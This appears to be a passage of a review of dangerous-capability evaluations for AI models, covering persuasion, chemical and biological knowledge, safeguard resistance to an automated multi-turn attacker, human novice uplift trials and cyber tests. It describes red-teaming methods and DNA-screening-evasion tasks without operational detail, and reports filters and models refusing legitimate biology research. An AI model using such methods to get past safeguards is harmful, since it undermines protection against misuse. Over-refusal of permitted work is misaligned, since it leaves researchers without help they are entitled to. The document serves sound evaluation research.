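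In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 percentage points of the bonus, compared with about 7 for professional canvassers. Claude Fable 5.1, a later model from the same developer, refused almost every episode of MakeMePay, the con-artist game. The models differ and the requests are very different, but the comparison suggests that a near-zero score on MakeMePay is poor evidence that such a model cannot persuade people to give money.

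Donations also raise the question of what a human trial should measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people that recorded both their attitude to a real petition and whether they signed it. Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05). A second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and again found no significant relation. The strategy that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, a range narrow enough that sampling error could hide a modest correlation. Even so, the result weakens the case for using attitude change as a stand-in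 for action, whether the people being persuaded are simulated or real. Before checking a simulation against people, an evaluator has to decide which human outcome represents the danger.

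## Knowledge, safeguards and harmful output in chemistry and biology

To misuse a chatbot for a chemical or biological attack, a person needs a model that has useful knowledge, complies when it should refuse, and produces usable output. Most tests cover only one of these stages, and different tests use different models, so their results can't be combined to assess any single model. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages on the same twelve commercial models: four of Anthropic's Claude models, four of OpenAI's GPT models, three from DeepSeek, and Kimi-K3 from Moonshot AI. It assumes an attacker with a general scientific education, ordinary paid access to the models and no laboratory. The tests assess only the text a model produces, and only trials with human participants can show whether people could act on it.

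### How each stage is scored

The knowledge test has 3,773 four-choice questions. Jin and colleagues score it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, in units called logits. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

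The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, and a model one logit better does so about 80% of the time. Difficulty comes from the share p of the twelve models that got the question right:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25)).

A question has a difficulty of 0.69 if half the models answer it correctly, and −0.69 if three-quarters do. A model's θ is then the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Because the formula allows for guessing, a correct answer to a question far above a model's level counts for less. The resulting rankings hardly differ from rankings by plain accuracy (ρ = 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry). The main gain is a standard error for each model, between 0.09 and 0.16 logits.

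Only 304 of the questions concern a specific hazard, and nearly all the rest cover prerequisite science. The models rank almost the same on those 304 as on the full set (ρ = 0.93), which suggests that the score largely reflects general scientific competence.

For the resistance test, an automated attacker holds 298 five-round conversations with each model, adapting its requests to the replies. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, awards up to 25 points each for four things: recognising the attempt, withholding hazardous content, staying coherent, and resisting until the end. Higher totals indicate safer behaviour, and the twelve models scored from 60.2 to 99.6. Eight of them lost the most points on withholding hazardous content. These eight more often recognised an attempt but still revealed some hazardous content than failed to notice the attempt.

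The harm test consists of 200 single open-ended queries. A program sorts the replies into visible refusals, empty replies and compliant answers. The judge rates only the compliant answers, on how complete, practicable and original they are and how easily a reader could get the resources they call for. The average rating is the model's conditional severity. Multiplying it by the share of queries the model answered gives

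expected harm = (1 − non-compliance rate) × conditional severity.

The models answered between 77% and 100% of the 200 queries. By the paper's count, 150 of these queries come from benchmarks of laboratory safety and ordinary laboratory protocols, so the answer rates are less alarming than they seem. For the same reason, conditional severity, which varies only from 69.3 to 78.0, probably measures in part how thorough a model's technical answers are.

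Jin and colleagues report these results as a profile because a logit, a judge's rating and a percentage can't be meaningfully added together. Each figure is also misleading by itself. A model may score high on knowledge but refuse to share it, or refuse nearly every query but give very usable answers to the rest. Even expected harm, which combines two of the figures, hides differences between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every query, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers but averaged 77.1 on the rest, so its expected harm (69.0) is almost the same. How much weight each stage should get in a decision depends on the threat.

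### Twelve models are too few to say how closely the stages are related

The table shows the rank correlations between stages. The last column gives the correlations recalculated from the published scores without the three oldest models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-3-Haiku and GPT-4o).

| Pair | ρ, twelve models | 95% interval | ρ, nine newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance | 0.557 | 0.022 to 0.875 | 0.28 |
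| Knowledge and conditional severity | 0.469 | −0.217 to 0.852 | −0.22 |
| Resistance and conditional severity | 0.326 | −0.283 to 0.782 | 0.03 |

With only twelve models, the data can't show that the first pair is more strongly related than the last. A true correlation of 0.3 would usually produce an observed value between −0.35 and 0.75, and a true correlation of 0.6 would usually produce one between 0.02 and 0.88. All three results fall within both ranges. It would take about thirty models for an observed correlation of 0.6 to rule out a true correlation of 0.3. None of the three results is statistically significant in a permutation test, which compares each result with those from random reorderings of the models.

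The intervals rule out near-perfect agreement, which is all Jin and colleagues claim when they call the stages "non-redundant". A knowledge score can't replace a resistance score. Claude-Opus-4 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, differ by only 0.01 logits in knowledge but by 29.7 points in resistance.

The positive correlations also depend heavily on the three oldest models, which score lowest on knowledge and give the least severe answers. Without them, all three correlations drop and one turns negative. With nine models left, the standard error is 0.35, so these correlations are imprecise too. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the persuasion tests, where most of the agreement came from the weaker models.

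The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. The institute attributes robust safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them, which would explain why models that know more don't reliably resist attacks better.

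The separate biology and chemistry scores can be arranged in a small version of Campbell and Fiske's table. Across the twelve models, knowledge of biology correlates with knowledge of chemistry at 0.70, and resistance in biology correlates with resistance in chemistry at 0.89. Knowledge and resistance correlate with each other at only 0.27 in biology and 0.66 in chemistry. The ranking of models therefore seems to depend more on whether an evaluator tests knowledge or resistance than on which of the two subjects is tested. An individual model's resistance can still differ between subjects. Claude-Opus-4 scores 97.0 in biology and 82.0 in chemistry, although its knowledge score is higher in chemistry.

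### Filters that drop requests without a reply

Resistance and expected harm correlate much more strongly, at −0.855 (interval −0.995 to −0.507). Models that withstand the attacker appear to do less harm, but part of this correlation comes from how the tests are scored. An empty reply earns nearly full marks for that turn on the resistance test and counts as zero harm on the harm test, so a filter that blanks out replies improves both scores. Expected harm also depends far more on how often a model withholds an answer (ρ = −0.92) than on how severe its answers are (−0.16), so the correlation is mostly between two measures of refusal.

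Some models often returned empty replies in the resistance test. Claude-Opus-4, Opus-4.5 and Opus-4.8 did so in 67.8%, 78.5% and 78.6% of turns, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in 15% and 28%, and the other seven models in under 3%. Jin and colleagues suspect a filter outside the model, because the replies came back blank with no error. Anthropic's programming guide *handle streaming refusals* supports this explanation for Claude. According to the guide, interfaces to Claude 4 and later models mark a filtered reply with a stop code and add no refusal message, so a test program that reads only the text would receive an empty reply. Anthropic also tells programmers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing. If a test doesn't do that, one block might lead to several empty turns, which would inflate the percentages.

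The next table shows how much the filter affects expected harm. In the first ranking, empty replies count as safe. In the second, only visible refusals count, and each empty reply is assigned the model's average severity. First place means the least expected harm.

| Model | Empty replies to harm queries | Expected harm, empty replies safe | Place | Expected harm, visible refusals only | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
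| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 19.5% | 58.3 | 1 | 73.0 | 7 |
| Claude-Opus-4 | 13.5% | 63.5 | 2 | 73.5 | 8 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 17.0% | 63.9 | 3 | 77.2 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% | 64.1 | 4 | 66.3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 67.0 | 5 | 67.0 | 2 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.5% | 67.3 | 6 | 67.6 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0% | 67.7 | 7 | 67.7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.0% | 69.0 | 8 | 75.2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 69.2 | 9 | 69.2 | 5 |
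| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 69.6 | 10 | 69.6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 73.6 | 11 | 73.6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 75.7 | 12 | 75.7 | 11 |

When only visible refusals are counted, Claude-Opus-4.8 drops from third place to last, and the two rankings correlate at only 0.20. The difference matters if an attacker can get around the filter. But this count may be too harsh, since the model might have refused many of the blocked queries itself.

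The resistance test provides little evidence about the models behind the filters. In conversations with no empty turns, Claude-Opus-4 scores 69.4 instead of 89.9 and falls from sixth place to ninth. Opus-4.5 and Opus-4.8 stay near 99, but on only 37 and 57 of the 298 conversations, presumably those least likely to trigger the filter. If every entirely blank conversation scored zero, all three models would be at the bottom. That is a lower bound, not a realistic estimate, but it shows how little can be learned from the test about their trained refusals. When neither score gives credit for empty responses, the correlation between resistance and expected harm weakens from −0.855 to about −0.15.

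Filters can also lower scores on the knowledge test, which counts empty answers as wrong. Claude-Opus-4.8 ranks second in chemistry but ninth in biology, where it is less accurate than the older Opus-4.5 (78.4% against 84.7%). Jin and colleagues don't report how many of these answers were empty, but a biology filter is a plausible cause of the lower score. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found that the provider blocked 33.1% of legitimate biology questions to Opus 4.8 and none to Gemini 3.5. If a filter is the cause here, it makes the model look both more resistant and less knowledgeable than it is.

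Filters also account for much of the refusing in other biology tests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen combinations of model and agent software on legitimate research tasks and on tasks that concealed a hazard. They recorded filter blocks separately from refusals by the model. When GPT-5.5 was given legitimate tasks, filters blocked it 40% of the time and the model itself refused only 4% of the time. Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the legitimate ones (r = 0.91), so the safeguards seem to respond to wording more than to the underlying danger, and a high refusal rate may come from a filter that also blocks legitimate work.

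Refusal rates also vary widely between models. On the biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), they range from 0.6% for models such as DeepSeek V3.2 to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi-K3, a later model from the same developer, refused only 4.5% of the FUSE harm queries. The gap between the two Kimi results could come from the prompts or the models, but a refusal rate on one test is a poor guide to the rate on another.

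### Changes over 41 months, and a small cyber pilot

The twelve models came out between March 2023 and August 2026. Over that period, knowledge scores rose in every family with more than one model, except that Claude's biology score fell. Resistance rose from 65.3 to 96.3 for GPT and from 76.2 to 99.6 for Claude, partly because of the filter. DeepSeek's resistance rose less, from 60.2 to 73.3.

Conditional severity rose between the first and latest model in each family, from 69.3 to 78.0 for Claude, from 69.6 to 72.8 for GPT and from 74.3 to 77.1 for DeepSeek. Some of the change may come from comparing different kinds of model, since Claude's series starts with a small one and ends with a large one. More thorough answers in general would also raise the score. Developers seem to have made models refuse more often without making the answers the models do give less usable.

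Jin and colleagues also tried the method on cyberattacks, using three older models, 75 multiple-choice questions and 16 simulated attacks. Here the models had working tools inside an isolated network, and the attacker followed a fixed three-round script.

| Model | Cyber knowledge | Cyber resistance | Cyber harm | Chemistry and biology resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 34.8 | 69.1 | 60.2 |
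| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 98.7% | 31.6 | 71.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 61.2 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

The team treats this as a second case of knowledge and resistance diverging, but the questions were so easy that the knowledge test barely separated the models. GPT-4o is the most resistant model in both domains, and the other two swap places. This is weak evidence about whether the ranking carries over between domains, because two unrelated rankings of three models would be identical one time in six. The tools and the attacker changed along with the domain, so the lower cyber scores don't show that safeguards are weaker there. The pilot mainly shows that the procedure can be run in another domain.

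### The judge keeps the order but not the level

Resistance and severity are both based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, so Jin and colleagues compared these with ratings from three specialists in chemical and biological safety. The specialists independently scored 50 conversations and 50 harm-test answers without seeing the tested model's name or GPT-4o-mini's score. They agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm (1 would mean identical scores).

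| | Judge's mean | Experts' mean | Difference | Rank correlation, judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 82.5 | 58.7 | +23.8 | 0.78 |
| Harm | 60.4 | 42.0 | +18.4 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o-mini, the judge, ranks items in roughly the same order as the experts but scores them much higher. Its safeguard scores make the models look better defended than the experts think they are, while its harm scores make their answers look more harmful. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix either score, because the error varies. On safeguards, the judge's score exceeds the experts' by a median of 3.5 points for conversations they considered safe and 46 points for those they considered unsafe. On harm, it overrates the mildest answers by about 32 points and the worst by only 2. One possible reason is that LLM judges overrate replies that agree to help but provide nothing of substance, as *HarmMetric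 Eval* (2025) found.

The scores therefore can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but they can help rank models. The ranking is much more reliable for resistance than for harm. When five other LLM judges rescored a sample for resistance, their average ranked the twelve models almost exactly as GPT-4o-mini had (ρ = 0.988). For harm, the correlation was 0.776, and GPT-4o-mini appeared biased towards giving its own family higher severity scores. It rated GPT answers 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for the other families. That gap of at least 5 points is large, given that all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of one another.

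Other LLM judges may not preserve the order of the models. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested models on a different safety task and found that two small judges ranked the models very differently from people (ρ = 0.26), partly because the judges marked safe refusals as dangerous. Each new judge therefore needs to be checked against experts, ideally on enough answers per model to compare model rankings directly. The FUSE check used 50 answers, an average of about four per model, which is too few for that.

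## Biology benchmarks and trials with human novices

FUSE and similar tests grade only what a model writes. To find out whether novices can use that output, researchers have given people with little biology training access to a model and set them written questions, planning exercises or laboratory work. Models outscore specialists on written tests, and novices answer such questions far better with a model than without one. But in the largest public laboratory trial, about as many novices finished the work without a model as with one.

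### Models outscore specialists on written tests

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the first model from the AI developer Reflection, with twelve others on six biology tests. All thirteen are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download them, so the comparison leaves out the leading closed models. Four of the tests are written, and the other two are agent tasks that involve designing orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the expert scores come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

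| Test | Size | Expert score | Best model | Beam | Beam's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 questions | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 questions | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% | 8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 questions | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% | 3 (tied) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 61.0% | 1 |
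| Fragment Design (agent task) | 10 sequences | – | 100% (three models) | 82.1% | 11 |
| Screening Evasion (agent task) | 10 sequences | – | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | 27.9% | 11 |

All thirteen models beat the expert scores on the molecular biology test (43.2%) and the human pathogen test (48.3%). The expert scores are low partly because the marking is strict. In three of the written tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. But the models were marked the same way, and on several of the tests the experts answered only questions matched to their own field.

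If a model counts as dangerous when it knows more than a typical specialist, these tests give the same result for nearly every model and no longer distinguish between models. Their rankings still differ: Beam places anywhere from first to eleventh, and another model, Inkling 1T, ties for first on Fragment Design but comes tenth on Screening Evasion. Some of this variation is noise, because a score near 60% on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 5 points, and only one point separates the top five models on the human pathogen test.

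The scoring rule also changes the models' ranking. Each model attempted every task three times. Beam ranks eleventh on Screening Evasion by its average score but fifth by its best attempt at each sequence. On Fragment Design, eleven of the thirteen models solved all ten sequences at least once. An attacker who can recognise a good answer and try again would care more about the best attempt than the average.

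### Novices answer written questions far better with a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use the models' knowledge. The study gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten novices without science degrees answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and agent tasks, mostly one each, either with language models or with only the internet. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

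Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The gain is large by either measure, but most answers were still wrong.

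Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without models 5.1% and experts 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%, in the same order. Of the four benchmarks with expert scores, experts beat novices with models only on the molecular biology test (32.5% against 25.3%). However, on these three tests experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of the novices' advantage over experts may come from extra time.

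On the remaining benchmark, a long virology design task, novices without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so models had less to add. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models alone on this task, two refused most or all of it, which may also have limited their help to novices. Uplift therefore depends on what the comparison group already has and on whether the model refuses the task.

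Safeguards otherwise seem to have been a weak obstacle. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from using a language model to analyze participants' written notes, so it may include people who met a refusal but didn't mention it.

The models' own scores poorly predicted how well people scored with the models' help. The table shows the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues give both scores in their comparison.

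| Benchmark | Models alone | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 25.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | 10.7% | 27.8% |

Novices scored about half as high as the models on the molecular biology test, matched them on the human pathogen test and beat them on Humanity's Last Exam. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.4, but four benchmarks are too few to tell whether this reflects a real relation.

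These figures compare benchmarks. They can't show which model helped most, because participants could switch freely between models and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. Assigning each participant one model at random would have answered that question, but the study would have needed many more people.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do biology work in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic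 sequence, using harmless materials. They received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instruction in laboratory technique. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial mostly tested how much they could help rather than how well their safeguards worked.

The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

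Other outcomes slightly favoured the model group. Its success rate was higher on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly on any of them. Cell culture came closest to significance, at 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059), and the model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that for 21 of the steps, more people reached the step with models than without. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the factor is above 1. They pooled the tasks after low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis, so this estimate counts for less than the main result.

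### What the null result excludes

A result of "no significant difference" is informative only if the trial could have detected a difference that matters. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They separately surveyed experts and experienced forecasters, who expected 27.0% with models and 12.0% without. Both predictions were far too high. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%, so the trial rules out both predicted rates for that group.

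Both predictions implied that models would slightly more than double the completion rate. The trial does not rule this out, since its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter way of claiming safety from such results. Evaluators should decide in advance how large an increase would be worrying, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and then test whether the data rule it out. The laboratory trial supports a claim of safety if the threshold is a fivefold increase, the paper's example, because the upper end of the trial's interval is well below five, but not if the threshold is a doubling.

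The trial also measured an average across ordinary novices, so it is weak evidence about an unusually gifted or persistent person, someone with university training in biology, or a group that can pool its skills. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. On the other hand, they provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even the people who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

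An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a standard three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the o1 group's total was four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but its own counts add up to two. Experts also gave hints to participants who were stuck, which makes it harder to attribute those participants' successes to the model or the internet.

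Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should concentrate on how models help or mislead people rather than on statistical significance. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Observations like these can explain a result, but measuring how much difference a model makes requires larger samples.

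### A planning trial with two 2026 models

The trials so far used models from 2024 and 2025. Reflection ran a small trial comparing two newer models, a pre-release version of Beam and Kimi K3. It recruited twenty people with no scientific training and at most an undergraduate education, assigned ten to each model, and gave them five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. An expert marked the plans on fourteen weighted criteria, but nobody carried them out.

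| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total points. Without that person, the group's mean falls to about 1. The trial therefore gives almost no information about which model helps more. Reflection reads it as slight evidence that Beam is safer and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

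The conclusion about uplift goes further than the data allow, because no group worked with the internet alone. Vaccaro and colleagues list a group without AI among the minimum requirements for measuring uplift. The low scores show that most novices could not use either model to produce a good plan in five hours. But the participant who scored 56 is the kind of case that worries risk assessors. One such case in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

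The benchmarks gave little basis for predicting Kimi K3's lead. Kimi K3 beats Beam on molecular biology, World-Class Biology and Screening Evasion, but Beam leads by about a point on the virology and human pathogen tests, whose subjects are closest to the planning task. The models' willingness to help may matter more than any of these scores. Reflection also gave the thirteen models 398 high-risk biology requests. The finished version of Beam refused 64.6% of them, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the trial version of Beam behaved similarly, some people in the Beam group may have scored zero because the model wouldn't help them.

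### Why the results differ

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this literature and find that uplift appears mainly in digital rather than physical tasks. They warn against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. A cautious comparison can still help test researchers' explanations.

Low statistical power probably explains some, but not all, of the gap. Expressed as an odds ratio, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, the laboratory trial's main result is about 0.8, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0. The interval for the computer-based trial is 2.63 to 6.87, so the two barely overlap. If the true effect were the same in both trials, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. For cell culture, where enough people succeeded to give a more precise estimate, the odds ratio is about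 1.8. That suggests a real benefit in the laboratory, but a smaller one than on written questions.

Both trials relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models can't explain the difference between their results. It could explain part of the gap between the laboratory result and today's benchmark scores. The models in the computer-based trial averaged 41.1% on human pathogen questions, while the thirteen open-weight models, which are newer, scored between 48.3% and 61.0% on a later release of that test. Neither group of novices scored any points on the earlier trial's screening-evasion task. Kimi K3 now averages 46.2% on a task of the same name, although the scoring may differ. A new laboratory trial might therefore find more uplift. Reflection says it has begun work on such trials for more capable models.

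Many researchers think the main obstacle for novices is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by watching and doing. The laboratory trial gives this view mixed support. In its favor, participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. But more than half of the novices without a model succeeded at cell culture, which depends heavily on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Models also seemed to help most with that task. Novices did worse at cloning, partly because they lacked correct information. The task required choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often named wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

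Chan and colleagues cite a dissenting analysis, according to which assessments like this one overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge because current models can accurately guide a user through demanding virology work. They also describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts from o4-mini-high. A novice might not be able to follow even accurate guidance, but automation could remove some of the manual steps they would otherwise have to learn.

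Another explanation, with stronger evidence, is that novices used the models poorly. On the molecular biology test, novices would have scored almost twice as high by handing in the models' answers unchanged, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose it. Participants who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

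Novices in the computer-based trial could also paste expert-written questions into a model, and about 80% of them asked for answers directly. Participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong and decide what to do next. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the help novices get because specialists write the questions in technical language that a novice would not think to use.

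The planning exercises support this explanation, since they involve no laboratory work. Nearly all the novices scored zero, even though they used Kimi K3 or Beam, which both score more than twice as high as experts on virology questions. If the difficulty began only in the laboratory, the novices should have written good plans. Refusals, strict marking and the time limit may have contributed to the low scores, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, much of the models' advantage seems to disappear when people move from set questions to an open-ended project, even before they start laboratory work.

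The choice of outcome can also reverse the conclusion drawn from a single trial. The laboratory participants who used models completed the full sequence slightly less often than those who didn't, but they did better at almost every step along the way. Completion is closer to the actual harm, but it is so rare that it is informative only in a very large trial. Progress through the steps is easier to measure, and someone who gets further in eight weeks may eventually finish, but this measure also gives partial credit to people who might never finish.

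### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Laboratory trials take months and developers release models every few weeks, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. They express uplift as a ratio, U: the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. They would then fit a regression of the form

U = β₀ + β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β says how much uplift changes with that score. (They leave out the constant β₀, which a fitted model would normally include.) After fitting the equation to past trials, an evaluator could estimate the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores and run a human trial only if the estimate crossed a set threshold.

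Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the equation, and the data for doing so are limited. Their list of published evaluations contains nine uplift ratios from five studies, which used different tasks and scored them differently. The most useful ratios come from Anthropic, which tested several models on the same exercise.

| Exercise | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
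|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to acquire a biological weapon, first study | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| Plan to acquire a biological weapon, later study | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Reconstruct a virus | 1.32 | – | 1.82 | 1.97 |

Within each exercise, newer and larger models give more uplift, as the proposal requires. But only Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 appear in both of the exercises that compare models, and any two models would keep the same order half the time by chance. Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 2.1 in one study of acquisition planning and 1.5 in another, a difference of 0.6, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 differ by only 0.15. In a regression on such data, it would be hard to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a different trial.

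Another problem is that the ratio depends on how well people do without help. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect success with models would have given a ratio of only 1.8. On virology questions, where unaided novices scored 5.1%, the ratio could have reached almost 20. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but an infinite value can't be used in a regression. An odds ratio would remove the upper limit, but not the problem of groups with no successes.

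A proper test of the proposal would measure uplift for many models on the same task. Testing ten models with 77 people each, as in the laboratory trial, would require 770 participants plus a comparison group. The rank correlation with a benchmark would still have a standard error of 0.33, and each model's uplift would be as uncertain as in the original trial. Computer-based tasks are cheaper and could cover more models, but someone would have to show that uplift on those tasks predicts uplift in a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task if its correlation with the target task is at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation, which is too little to decide whether to skip a human trial.

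Benchmarks can still help to decide which models need a trial. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it, so a low score is some reassurance, unless it comes from refusals or a filter. A high score is much less informative. Novices using models that beat experts on virology questions showed a fourfold gain in one trial and no clear gain in another. If a score above the expert level triggers a human trial, nearly all of the thirteen open-weight models now need one, and the benchmarks give little help in deciding which to test first.

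## Cyber tasks, simulated networks and time horizons

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so automated agent tasks can test a model's attacks directly. This makes evaluation easier than in biology, where evaluators need people and laboratories to find out whether a model's knowledge can be put to practical use. But the automated tasks don't show how much a model would help a human attacker.

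Many of the main results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a research non-profit. AISI tests models on short cyber challenges and on simulated company networks. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### Three yardsticks

| | Short cyber tasks | Simulated network | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
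| What the model faces | One small system with a weakness | Linked machines, with a foothold already gained | Many separate tasks that take people from seconds to many hours |
| What counts as success | Retrieving a hidden "flag" | Reaching the end of the attack | Passing a task's automatic check |
| The resulting number | Average success rate | Attempts finished, and average steps completed | Task length at which predicted success is 50% or 80% |

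AISI's short tasks come in four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which usually means ten or more years of experience. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, and only eight of those are at expert level. Models usually get five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million or 50 million tokens, the units of text they read and write.

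The best-known simulated network is The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts.

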